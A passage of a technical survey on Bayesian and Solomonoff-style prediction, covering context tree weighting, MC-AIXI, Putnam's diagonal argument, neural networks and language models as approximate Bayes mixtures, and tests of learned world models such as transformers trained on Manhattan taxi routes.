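The posterior over trees is as tractable here as the predictive distribution. Kontoyiannis and colleagues calculate the posterior weight of any tree by multiplying its prior weight by the KT probabilities at its leaves, then dividing by the value at the root.

They also find the most probable tree exactly. At each node, their algorithm keeps the larger of the two terms instead of adding them. In the example, the terms at the root are 5/2048 and 100/2048, so the algorithm selects the tree with one-symbol memory. Its running time grows only in proportion to the depth and the length of the data. They applied their methods to a recording of about four million data points from a nerve cell's firing, allowing for memories of up to 1,500 steps.

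The selected tree and its weight indicate how far back the source's memory goes, which the forecast of 6/7 doesn't. A tree with unnecessary branches could represent the same source, but its prior covers more unknown chances. For example, if the source has no memory, the odds against the tree with one-symbol memory typically grow roughly in proportion to √n.

The full posterior is harder to use than the predictive only because it is so large. The predictive is a single number, but at depth 96 there are too many trees to list their weights. A second algorithm lists the k most probable trees, but the computation it needs grows quickly with k. To explore the rest, Kontoyiannis and colleagues take a random walk through the trees, adding or removing branches at each step. The recursion also allows exact random draws from the posterior. Each draw starts at the root and stops at each node it reaches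 with probability equal to the first term's share of W there. Otherwise it continues to both of the longer contexts. In the example, the chance of stopping at the root is 1/21, which is the posterior weight of the tree with no memory.

### An agent that plans with context trees

AIXI's rule requires summing over all programs and searching through every possible future. Veness and colleagues replaced both steps with procedures a computer can carry out, and named the resulting agent MC-AIXI.

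The agent turns each percept into bits and predicts each bit with a separate context tree. The contexts include recent actions, but the agent never updates its counts on its own actions. Like AIXI's mixture, the agent's mixture therefore predicts what follows an action without giving the action a probability.

The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search. It draws hundreds or thousands of possible futures from the mixture, spends more of them on actions that have done well so far, and compares the average rewards. Within each simulated future, it updates its counts as though the percepts were real, then reverses the updates afterwards, so its plans can take account of what it would learn along the way. The agent never looks at the posterior weight of any tree. An earlier agent, BLHT, predicted with only the most probable tree, and Veness and colleagues note that the mixture has a much stronger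 convergence guarantee.

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" tests MC-AIXI on nine problems, including mazes, noughts and crosses, and a simple form of poker. The agent started without knowing the rules. On the eight smaller problems, it did at least as well as two earlier learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever a comparison was possible. The paper also replaces the agent's planner with a simpler one, which simulates each action followed by random actions.

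| Problem | Average reward with tree search | Average reward with the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Extended tiger | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the rock-paper-scissors problem, the opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it plays rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors, which loses to rock a third of the time, and then to beat the repeated rock with paper. This earns an average of 0.25 per round, which the agent achieved. In "extended tiger", a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent can listen for the tiger only while sitting down, but must stand up before opening a door. The simpler planner lost reward on average because the problem requires several steps in the right order.

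The largest problem was a version of Pacman with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

Veness and colleagues describe two main limitations of MC-AIXI. It does badly if no tree of moderate size predicts its environment, and they thought it was unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. It also can't plan far enough ahead to explore as AIXI does. In the lever example, AIXI tried the new lever only if it had at least ten steps left. MC-AIXI planned between 2 and 12 steps ahead while learning, so its designers also made it take random actions.

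### Putnam's diagonal sequence

A deeper tree removes some of these failures, but no computable predictor can avoid them all. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963, in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal rule for measuring how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam required such a rule to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no rule can do both.

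The proof starts with any computable predictor and constructs a sequence on which it fails. At each step, we run the predictor on the sequence so far. If it assigns probability below 1/2 to a 1, we append a 1, and otherwise we append a 0.

If the predictor is the KT estimator with no memory, we first write a 0, because its estimate of the probability of a 1 is 1/2. The estimate then falls to 1/4, so we write a 1. That brings it back to 1/2, and we write another 0. The result is 0, 1, 0, 1, repeating forever, which is the sequence the depth-1 mixture was learning to predict in the example above.

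The depth-1 mixture has its own diagonal sequence. If the symbol before the data is again a 1, the construction begins like this:

| Sequence so far | Mixture's probability for a 1 | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.563 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.643 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.444 | 1 |

The block 0, 1, 1, 0 then repeats forever. A depth-2 mixture can learn this sequence because the last two symbols always determine the next one, but it fails on another sequence.

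If a predictor is computable, so is its diagonal sequence. The predictor gives each symbol in this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least 1 bit per symbol, which is no better than random guessing. Someone who knew the program for the sequence would lose nothing. Adding that program to the predictor's hypotheses would produce a new predictor with its own diagonal sequence.

The argument doesn't apply to M because no program can compute M's diagonal sequence. In 1964, Solomonoff also considered a simpler predictor, a mixture of all computable probability assignments. It meets Putnam's first condition too, but Solomonoff noted that it isn't computable either.

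The difficulty with that mixture is that no program can list exactly the programs that always give an answer. If one could, we could write a new program that takes a number n, runs the nth program on the list with input n, and adds 1 to the result. It would always give an answer, so it would have to be on the list, but it would differ from every program there. M's list avoids this contradiction by including programs that may run forever without answering, which is why its hypotheses are semimeasures.

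### Good predictors have to be complex

A program for the diagonal sequence needs only the predictor's own program and a few more instructions. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits and the instructions take 50, the predictor fails on a sequence that a 1,050-bit program can generate. A predictor that learns every sequence up to a certain complexity must therefore be nearly that complex, as Shane Legg proved in 2006. Context tree weighting has quite a short program, so it can't learn some fairly simple sequences.

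In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) uses Legg's theorem to question the hope that a short, elegant algorithm for intelligence would be safe because people could understand it. He thinks such an algorithm may exist but would become too complicated to understand by the time it had learned enough to predict well. He compares this with language models, which are complicated once trained even though their training algorithm is fairly simple. He calls the essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification".

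A commenter reaches a similar conclusion from the complexity of the world. A program that can deal with the world needs a vast number of facts, such as that tires are usually black. Source code containing all of them would be enormous. The program could learn them instead, but then its short source code would reveal little about what it had learned.

Legg's theorem supports only part of Wyeth's argument. It shows that a powerful predictor needs a long description, but a long description can still be readable, as an encyclopedia is. Wyeth adds that knowledge in its most compressed form looks like random noise. This is true of compressed files in general, but a predictor doesn't have to store its knowledge in that form. Wyeth himself expects a deeper understanding of intelligence could lead to somewhat more elegant and much safer algorithms.

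### How far M is from computable

A program can approximate from below the probability that M assigns to a whole sequence, but it cannot approximate M's predictions this way. Leike and Hutter proved this in 2015, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof that resembles Putnam's.

Suppose a program could approximate M's predictions from below. We could then use it to construct a sequence. We write 1s until the program confirms that M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because "1 forever" is a computable sequence and M learns it. We then write a 0, start another run of 1s, and repeat the process forever.

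A program can carry out every step, so the sequence is computable and M's predictions should converge on it. But M gives each of the infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2. This is a contradiction, so no such program exists.

| | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| Predictions of context tree weighting | Compute them exactly |
| M's probability for a sequence | Approximate it from below |
| M's predictions | Produce estimates that converge but may get worse along the way |

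If M is rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one, a program can approximate even the probabilities of whole sequences only in the weaker sense of the last row.

Anyone forecasting with such estimates would have to decide when to stop improving each one. Sterkenburg points out that if a program can make that decision, the resulting forecaster is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can make it, the forecaster is no more usable than M. A more powerful kind of computer would not help, because we could repeat the diagonal argument for all the predictors computable by a machine that solves the halting problem, and again at every higher level.

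### The choice of machine

M also depends on the choice of universal machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives an example. After ten 0s, most people would expect another 0. In an ordinary programming language, the program "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten 0s, then print 1 forever". If it is 15 bits shorter, and these are the only two hypotheses, the odds are 32,768 to 1 in favour of another 0.

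But someone could design a universal machine on which the second program is 15 bits shorter than the first, and the same method would then give odds of 32,768 to 1 in favour of a 1. (Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem in 1955 with the invented word "grue", which applies to things already observed that are green and to things not yet observed that are blue.) Nothing in the definition of M makes one machine better than the other. Sterkenburg adds that if we choose two machines after seeing a sequence, we can make the ratio between the probabilities they give it as large as we like.

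The usual reply is that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. Each machine can simulate the other, so the two mixtures dominate each other. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem then implies that their forecasts of the whole future merge with probability one (Neth states this for the rescaled versions of M). In the example, one more symbol rules out one of the two programs.

### Neth's dilemma

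The usual reply to the objection that M is incomputable is that we can approximate it, for instance by running only programs up to a certain length, each for a limited time. Solomonoff argued in 1997 that his method could still serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for practical ones. Neth argues that this reply conflicts with the reply about machines, because two computable approximations need not converge to the same forecasts.

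Two simple forecasters illustrate this. One always gives the next symbol probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2, so its diagonal sequence is 0 forever. The other gives a prior weight of 1/2 to this fair coin and 1/2 to "0 forever". If the source emits only 0s, then after ten symbols the second forecaster gives a probability of 1,024/1,025 that the 0s will never stop. The first always gives this a probability of zero. As the 0s continue, their disagreement about the whole future approaches the maximum.

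Before seeing any data, the second forecaster gives this outcome a probability of 1/2. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved a general result of this kind in 2018. If one forecaster gives positive probability to some event that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement.

Acceptable approximations would converge if we required them all to give zero probability to the same events. But every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, so they would all have to rule out the same computable sequences from the start. Neth objects that this gives up what made Solomonoff's method attractive, which was its ability to learn any computable pattern. Its defenders therefore can't have both guaranteed convergence and a method that someone can use.

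A defender might say that M gives their real probabilities and that the approximation is only a tool for reporting them. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if anyone could really have M as a prior. He doubts anyone could, because a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior. The problem is less serious for subjective Bayesians, who think a prior expresses a person's own assumptions and never expected everyone to agree.

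A comment on Wyeth's essay suggests a way to limit what an approximation misses, using the halting probability, which is the chance that a universal machine eventually stops when its program consists of random bits. Someone who knew the first 20 binary digits of this number could run more and more programs for longer and longer until the ones that had stopped accounted for that much probability. The programs that stop later would then have a combined weight of less than about one in a million.

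Each further digit halves the weight of the sequences the predictor misses and makes the predictor one bit longer, which fits Legg's theorem. But any program can produce only a limited number of these digits, and the running time would soon become impossibly long. The weights also depend on the machine, so a sequence that is negligible for one person could be important to another who uses a different machine.

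Sterkenburg agrees with Neth that approximations need not converge, but he is more sceptical that M is a useful ideal. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation of M for some choice of universal machine and resource limits. Even a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 would qualify. The advice to approximate M therefore rules out no computable predictor, and no approximation learns every computable pattern, which is the property that made M attractive.

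He thinks the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Justifying a particular approximation would require showing that its assumptions suit the data, which a statistician has to do anyway. Context tree weighting makes its main assumption explicit, namely that the next symbol depends on at most the last D symbols. Users can check whether D is large enough by running the algorithm at several depths and comparing the log losses.

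## Neural networks trained to predict the next observation

Context tree weighting computes a Bayes mixture exactly because its inventors found a recursion for one particular set of hypotheses. Most sets have no such recursion, but a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters, can learn to approximate the mixture's predictive distribution for them too. Its designers only have to generate sample sequences from the hypotheses and train the network to predict each next symbol.

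### Why log loss leads to the predictive

In each round of training, a program draws a hypothesis ν with probability w(ν) and generates a sequence from it. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to lower its log loss in predicting that sequence. The network receives the symbols but no label for the hypothesis that generated them.

Suppose the hypotheses are the 1/4 coin and the 3/4 coin, with equal weights. Out of 512 training sequences, about 48 begin with 1, 1, 0. The 1/4 coin produces 12 of these and the 3/4 coin 36. Another 1 follows in 3 of the 12 and in 27 of the 36, which makes 30 out of 48, or 0.625. The network has the same input in all 48 cases, so it has to give the same forecast p for a 1 each time. Its average loss is

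−0.625 · log₂ p − 0.375 · log₂(1 − p).

The expected loss is lowest where 0.625/p = 0.375/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.625, the mixture's predictive probability. The expected loss there is 0.954 bits, compared with 1.009 bits for a network that used only the likelier coin and forecast 0.75.

The same argument works after any sequence x, because the fraction of training sequences that continue x with the symbol a approaches ξ(xa)/ξ(x). Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, write the expected log loss of any predictor ρ on whole sequences as

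H(ξ) + KL(ξ, ρ).

The entropy H(ξ) is the expected loss of the mixture. The relative entropy KL(ξ, ρ) is zero if ρ equals ξ and positive otherwise, so every other predictor has a higher expected loss.

This procedure doesn't use posterior weights. A network could reach the lowest loss with the two coins by tracking the weight of each coin, or by counting ones and zeros and applying the formula in d from the first section, and training rewards both equally. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new sequence only through the symbols in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network as an amortised Bayesian predictor, because training does in advance the work that Bayes' rule would require on every sequence.

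The network's predictions match the mixture's exactly only in the ideal case where some setting of its parameters reproduces the mixture, training finds that setting, and the test sequences come from sources that had positive weight in training.

### What imperfect training costs

Suppose limited capacity or incomplete training leaves the network's expected loss η bits above the mixture's. Li and Teng prove that on a source with prior weight w, the network's total expected squared error is at most about

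1.1 · ( log₂(1/w) + η/w ).

For a source with a weight of 2^(−20) and a gap of 0.01 bits, this limit is about 11,500, while the mixture's limit is 13.9.

The bound is this large because training hardly penalises errors in rare contexts. Take a sequence y that the mixture produces about once in a million times, with probability 2^(−20). A network could copy the mixture everywhere except in the 10,000 steps after y, where it gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each. This raises its expected loss by at most 10,000/2^20, or 0.0095 bits. But on a deterministic source that begins with y, each of those forecasts has a squared error of 1/2, for a total of 5,000. Li and Teng prove that for the universal mixture, infinitely many computable sources allow failures of this size, up to a constant factor. (They used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, which they then checked and revised.)

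The network does much better on average over sources, where each source counts in proportion to its prior weight. Its squared error then exceeds the mixture's by at most η ln 2, or 0.007 in this example. The mixture's forecast is the posterior-weighted average of the sources' forecasts, so the cross terms cancel when one expands the squares, and the extra error depends only on how far the network's forecast is from the mixture's. A network can therefore do almost as well as the mixture on a broad benchmark and still fail badly on a rare kind of problem.

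Genewein and colleagues divide a network's loss on a source μ into the entropy of μ, the relative entropy from μ to M, and the relative entropy from M to the network. This division is exact only as an average over sources. For a single source, the last term must be averaged over that source's own sequences, and the example with y shows how much larger this can make it.

Designers can protect a rare family of sources by giving it a larger share of the training data. Li and Teng bound the extra error on a family, compared with an ideal predictor for that family alone. Raising the family's share from 1 to 20 per cent lowers this bound from 8.9 to 2.1, provided that training comes within 0.01 bits of the mixture in both cases.

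Because training data are finite, a network may also give probability zero to a symbol that never followed some context in training. If the symbol can occur there, the expected log loss is infinite. Squared error is bounded, and Li and Teng show that the part of it due to limited data shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences of a given length.

None of these limits covers a source that had no weight in training. For such a source, the mixture itself may predict badly, as it did for the fair coin with two biased hypotheses, and the network's predictions may also differ from the mixture's.

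### Comparisons with exact predictors

Researchers can check the theory where an exact Bayesian predictor exists. Genewein and colleagues review several such tests. In an early one, recurrent networks trained on coin tosses gave the same forecasts as exact Bayes on new coins. A harder test used coins whose chance of a 1 changed at unannounced times. Trained networks closely matched the exact algorithm, and their forecasts adapted quickly after a change. The training data in effect set a network's prior, so a network trained under one assumption about when changes happen did worse on data generated under another, as does the exact algorithm for the first assumption.

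In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used context tree weighting as the benchmark for neural networks. They generated sequences from random trees of depth up to 24 and trained five kinds of network in three sizes each. Training used 64 million sequences of 256 symbols. On 6,000 new sequences, the largest transformer (the kind of network behind language models) matched the log loss of context tree weighting. The largest LSTM, which reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory, also matched it.

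The agreement did not extend to longer sequences. At 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the LSTMs got somewhat worse and the transformers failed completely. Genewein and colleagues think the likely cause is that transformers label each symbol with its position, and their training had not included labels beyond 256. Context tree weighting has no such limit. The transformers' forecasts agreed with its recursion up to 256 symbols, but they had not learned a method that works on longer sequences.

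Prior-data fitted networks apply the same idea to ordinary statistical problems. A program generates many small data sets from a prior, and the network learns to predict a missing label from the other rows. To analyse a real table, such as one of patients and diagnoses, the user inputs it to the network, which returns a forecast in a single pass without further training. TabPFN, the best-known example, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The prior can be any program that generates data sets, even if nobody could write down its posterior. The forecasts are approximately Bayesian for that prior, so their quality on a real table depends on whether the generated tables resemble it.

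### Training on the output of random programs

If the training sequences come from a universal machine with random input, the mixture that minimises log loss is M. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to approximate this setup. Because programs can run forever, the researchers stopped each one after 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells or 256 output symbols. They prove that the resulting distribution converges to M as the limits on program length, running time and output length increase. A network with enough capacity and training would then approach either M or its normalised version, depending on how the loss treats programs that stop early.

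Most random programs print nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues obtained 137 times as many interesting ones by choosing instructions according to their usual order in useful programs instead of uniformly. They prove that this still gives a universal mixture under mild conditions, chiefly that every program keeps a positive probability. The new mixture is M for a different universal machine, so favouring certain programs amounts to choosing a machine. For an imperfect network, switching from one machine's prior to another's can multiply the effect of the gap η in Li and Teng's bound by up to 4^10, or about a million, if the two machines need 10 extra bits to simulate each other.

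Nobody can compare these networks with M directly. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead compared them with the probability of the program that produced each output, after removing redundant instructions from the program. M gives each output at least this probability, because it adds up the probabilities of all the programs that print it. The networks did better than this standard, although they weren't given the programs. M would also do better, so the result is consistent with the networks approximating M well but doesn't measure how close they came.

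The networks also transferred some of what they had learned to new problems. Transformers trained on program output became slightly more accurate on a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, and LSTMs did best on the tree sources. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks have M's universality. By Putnam's argument, the networks lack it, because a trained network is a computable predictor.

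### Language models as Solomonoff predictors

Language models also learn by minimising log loss, but on text instead of program output. Several papers describe them as approximations to Solomonoff induction, with some claims based on proofs and others on analogy.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The lowest log loss belongs to the mixture of the training sources | Proved |
| With random programs as sources, that mixture approaches M | Proved |
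| A nearly optimal network has little extra error on average over its training sources | Proved |
| Human text is close to a sample from a universal mixture | Analogy |
| The forecasts of a trained language model are close to M's | Analogy |

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to prove the last of these. They turn a language model into a set of programs, each containing a compressed version of a text x and a random seed for continuing it. The better the model predicts x, the shorter the compressed version is. Training therefore raises the sum of 2^(−length) over these programs, which can't exceed M(x) because M includes them all.

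This shows that training raises a lower bound on M, but Wan and Mei give no limit on the remaining gap. The same construction works for a model that always gives each symbol a probability of 1/2. On a sequence of 0s, that model keeps giving the next 0 a probability of 1/2, while M soon gives it a probability close to 1. Even a close match in the probabilities of whole sequences wouldn't guarantee similar predictions, and Hutter's predictor based on the shortest program is an example. Wan and Mei also build the trained parameters into the universal machine so that they add nothing to the length of the programs. They are therefore comparing the language model with the M of a machine that already contains it.

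Genewein and colleagues argue more cautiously that, because text, code and mathematics come from many different processes, a model trained on them approximates a mixture that is heavily biased but roughly universal. They accept that the gap between such a model and Solomonoff induction is still large and will never be zero. No one has shown that human writing gives positive weight to every computable source, or what those weights would be.

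Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that minimizing log loss only fits a model to the conditional probabilities the data supply. This agrees with the derivation above, in which the mixture comes from the training data. Their argument doesn't count against training on random programs, because there the data supply M's probabilities.

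They also tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits produced by a known set of programs. They compared the models with a Krichevsky-Trofimov code, the estimator in context tree weighting that uses only counts. By dominance, a mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.1 is never more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 symbols, all 26 models were further behind than this, by 4.5 to 128 bits, with a median of 36.5.

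On sequences of 256 symbols, the three best models fell 7 to 13 bits behind the code and then no further. A mixture that gave the code a weight between about 1/128 and 1/8,192 could do the same, so these three might still be Bayes mixtures with a less suitable prior. Other models kept falling further behind, which is hard to reconcile with any sizeable fixed weight. All the models were small or medium-sized by current standards, and many had heavily rounded parameters, so the largest models could behave differently.

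### Codes that need no posterior over parameters

Compression also measures prediction, because arithmetic coding can compress data to about as many bits as a forecaster's total log loss. Genewein and colleagues report that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only on text, compressed image patches to 48.0 per cent of their size and recorded speech to 21.0 per cent. The specialised formats did worse, with PNG compressing the images to 61.7 per cent and FLAC compressing the speech to 30.3 per cent.

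Decompressing the file also requires the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the test data took up only one. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues, 2025) notes that large models do worse than standard compressors once their parameters are counted in the compressed size. It reports that networks with up to 20 million parameters can still beat standard compressors, but only on kinds of data that they saw in training.

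A prequential code avoids sending the network's parameters. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender compresses the first block of data using the network's forecasts, the receiver decodes it, and both train their networks on it in the same way before the next block. The total code length is the summed log loss of the successive forecasts, the quantity Dawid proposed for judging a forecaster.

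Another kind of code uses an approximate posterior q over the hypotheses, or over a network's parameters. For data x, its expected length is

−log₂ ξ(x) + KL(q, true posterior).

If q is the exact posterior, the second term is zero and the code is as short as the mixture's. Any error in q makes the code longer. In the two-coin example, the mixture's code for 1, 1, 0 is 3.42 bits long. If q puts all its weight on the 3/4 coin, the code is 3.83 bits long, because that coin's true posterior weight is 0.75 and −log₂ 0.75 is 0.42.

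In 2018, Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier compared codes for deep networks and found that prequential codes were far shorter than codes built from an approximate posterior over the parameters. This suggests that for deep networks, good successive forecasts are much easier to obtain than a good posterior, though it doesn't show that an exact posterior would have performed badly.

### From forecasts back to a posterior

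A trained network gives only forecasts, but when the data are exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem makes it possible to partly recover the posterior from them. Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker use this in *Martingale posterior distributions*. Their method simulates the next observation from the predictive distribution, adds it to the data before forecasting the one after, and continues for many steps. It then calculates the quantity of interest from the completed data. Repeating the whole simulation many times gives a distribution for that quantity, called the martingale posterior.

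In the two-coin example, the predictive probability of a 1 after 1, 1, 0 is 0.625. A simulated 1 raises it to 0.7, and a simulated 0 lowers it to 0.5. In long simulations, the frequency of ones approaches 3/4 in three quarters of the runs and 1/4 in the rest. These shares of runs equal the posterior weights of the two coins, although the simulation used only the predictive probabilities.

The method recovers any quantity that an infinite sequence of observations would determine, such as a long-run frequency or average. It can't recover the odds between silver and copper coins. Ann's and Ben's forecasts produce the same simulated sequences, so the method can't reveal that Ann gave a third of her weight to the even mixture. In Dawid's example of an instrument with a factory error, it would give a distribution for the instrument's long-run average reading, which includes the error, rather than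 for the true mean.

The simulation also requires the forecasts to form a martingale, meaning that the expected value of the next forecast equals the current forecast. The two-coin mixture meets this condition, since 0.625 · 0.7 + 0.375 · 0.5 = 0.625. Fabian Falck and others tested whether leading language models of the time met it on exchangeable data. According to Genewein and colleagues, Falck's group found systematic violations.

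Such a violation shows that a model doesn't treat the data as exchangeable, but the model could still be a Bayes mixture of some other kind. People who invent coin tosses tend to switch between heads and tails too often, and a model trained on invented tosses might give a 1 a probability of 0.4 after a 1 and 0.6 after a 0. After a 0, its forecast for the next toss is therefore 0.6, but its expected forecast for the following toss is 0.6 · 0.4 + 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.48. These forecasts are right for a source that behaves this way. They would be useless for finding a coin's bias by simulation, because the simulated frequency of 1s would approach 1/2 even if the real data were a thousand 1s.

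Another explanation, from Genewein and colleagues, is that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a network with the lowest possible loss, which real models don't reach. The violations therefore don't refute the theory, but they are a good reason to check the condition before calculating a martingale posterior from a language model.

A user can also change a network's implicit posterior by choosing its input. Suppose a network has learned to predict coins whose chance of landing 1 is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After an input with 70 ones and 30 zeros, it gives another 1 a probability of 71/102, or about 0.70, and its later predictions stay close to those for a coin with a known chance of 0.7. But no input would make its predictions match those for a coin whose chance is known to be either 1/4 or 3/4, but not which. The posterior for the network's set of coins has a single peak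 after any data, so it can't concentrate on two separate values.

### Hypotheses written by a language model

Another approach has a language model write down hypotheses, then gives each one an explicit weight. Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, did this for Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new 5-by-5 grid of colours. GPT-4 proposed rules in English, such as "Objects duplicated vertically across grid height". Each rule's weight was proportional to its simplicity times its accuracy on the examples. The forecast for each cell was the weighted average of the rules' predictions.

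The comparison method started with equal weights and updated them by Bayes' rule, assuming a fixed chance of error in each cell.

| Puzzle | Number of rules | Cells correct, simplicity times accuracy | Cells correct, Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating columns | 6 | 64% | 48% |
| Move to the centre | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Alternating columns | 20 | 60% | 64% |

Each grid has 25 cells, so the differences amount to four cells in the first row and one in the last. Barber and colleagues say their method was better calibrated, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. They base this on its less extreme probabilities. They don't report a calibration statistic, and three puzzles would be too few to estimate one.

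The weights also differ from Solomonoff's. His prior halves with each extra bit, so a rule 10 bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight, while Barber and colleagues' simplicity score falls linearly from the shortest rule to the longest. Their method also uses accuracy instead of likelihood, so a rule that gets half the cells wrong keeps half its score however many examples contradict it. This makes the weights slow to concentrate, which may help when none of the rules is right, as on the alternating columns. In that respect the method is closer to SafeBayes than to Solomonoff induction.

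### Acting on learned forecasts

A network can assign the right probabilities to its training data and still mispredict the results of its own actions. Suppose gold is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the network learns from records of an expert who knew where it was and always opened that door. In the records, gold follows every choice. If the network now chooses a door by sampling from its own predictions, it predicts gold with certainty whichever door it opens, although the real chance is 1/2. The prediction is wrong because the network's choice, unlike the expert's, is not evidence of where the gold is.

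Genewein and colleagues call this a causal delusion. AIXI avoids it because its hypotheses take actions as given and only percepts count as evidence. Genewein and colleagues describe a recent proposal by Pedro Ortega to apply the same rule to a mixture that predicts both actions and observations. The agent samples its actions from the mixture but updates the weights only on observations. In the example, opening the left door would leave the odds even, so the agent would correctly expect gold with probability 1/2. Ortega proved a finite limit on the total divergence between the agent's actions and those of the policy it is meant to follow. Training a network this way would require an environment or simulator in which it can act, because records of other people's actions don't show what follows from its own.

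## Tests of whether good predictors hold the right model of the world

*Gears vs Behavior*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a sealed gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, and the winning program is extremely accurate. But a box with three gears and a box with five can turn the wheel in exactly the same way, so the program's forecasts can't be used to predict what someone would find on opening the box.

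The essay argues that the gears matter even to someone who cares only about the wheel. A person who has seen the gears can work out what will happen if someone attaches a motor and turns the crank faster than anyone did while collecting the data, or throws a switch that disconnects the gears. The Phillips curve is a real example. Almost a century of data showed low unemployment whenever inflation was high. In the 1970s, after central banks had pursued more inflation and people had come to expect it, inflation and unemployment were both high. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted this breakdown from models of how individuals form expectations.

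A model without gears can still predict very well if data are plentiful and nothing about the system changes. The essay gives Solomonoff induction as the ideal case.

To check whether a neural network has learned the mechanism that produces its data, researchers can train it on sequences from a world they understand completely, then test it on related tasks or examine its internal activity.

### Routes through Manhattan

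In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as north or south-east. The training data did not include the map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

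All three networks did well by ordinary measures. The turns they ranked most likely were nearly always legal, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

However, predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a model has recovered the rules of a game. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though its predictions contain no information about the board. A model has provably recovered all the rules if its set of possible next moves is exactly right after every sequence, but a model that is nearly always right may have recovered almost none of them.

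Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, should allow the same continuations, and the compression score measures how often this holds for a network. If the intersections or destinations differ, the continuations should differ too, and the distinction score is the share of those differences that the network finds.

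| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

They also drew a map from the random-walk network's routes, adding a false street only where a route needed one. This map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

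When detours replaced 1 per cent of the shortest-route network's choices with the least likely legal turn, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent, the share fell to 6 per cent. The random-walk network still completed about half its routes when detours replaced three quarters of its choices.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later found a good map inside the random-walk network. They could read the taxi's current position from the network's internal activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections, and could tell which intersection a move would lead to in 89.2 per cent of cases. To check whether the network used this information, they changed the encoded position to another intersection next to the destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network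 gave the right move from the new position more than half the time.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to how the network tracks its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. On long rides with the destination still far away, the signal for the true position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can take over. Such situations are common in Vafa and colleagues' tests but very rare in training. In 94 of the pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the network failed the compression test although its activity encoded the correct intersection after both routes. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout a ride, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still well below 1.

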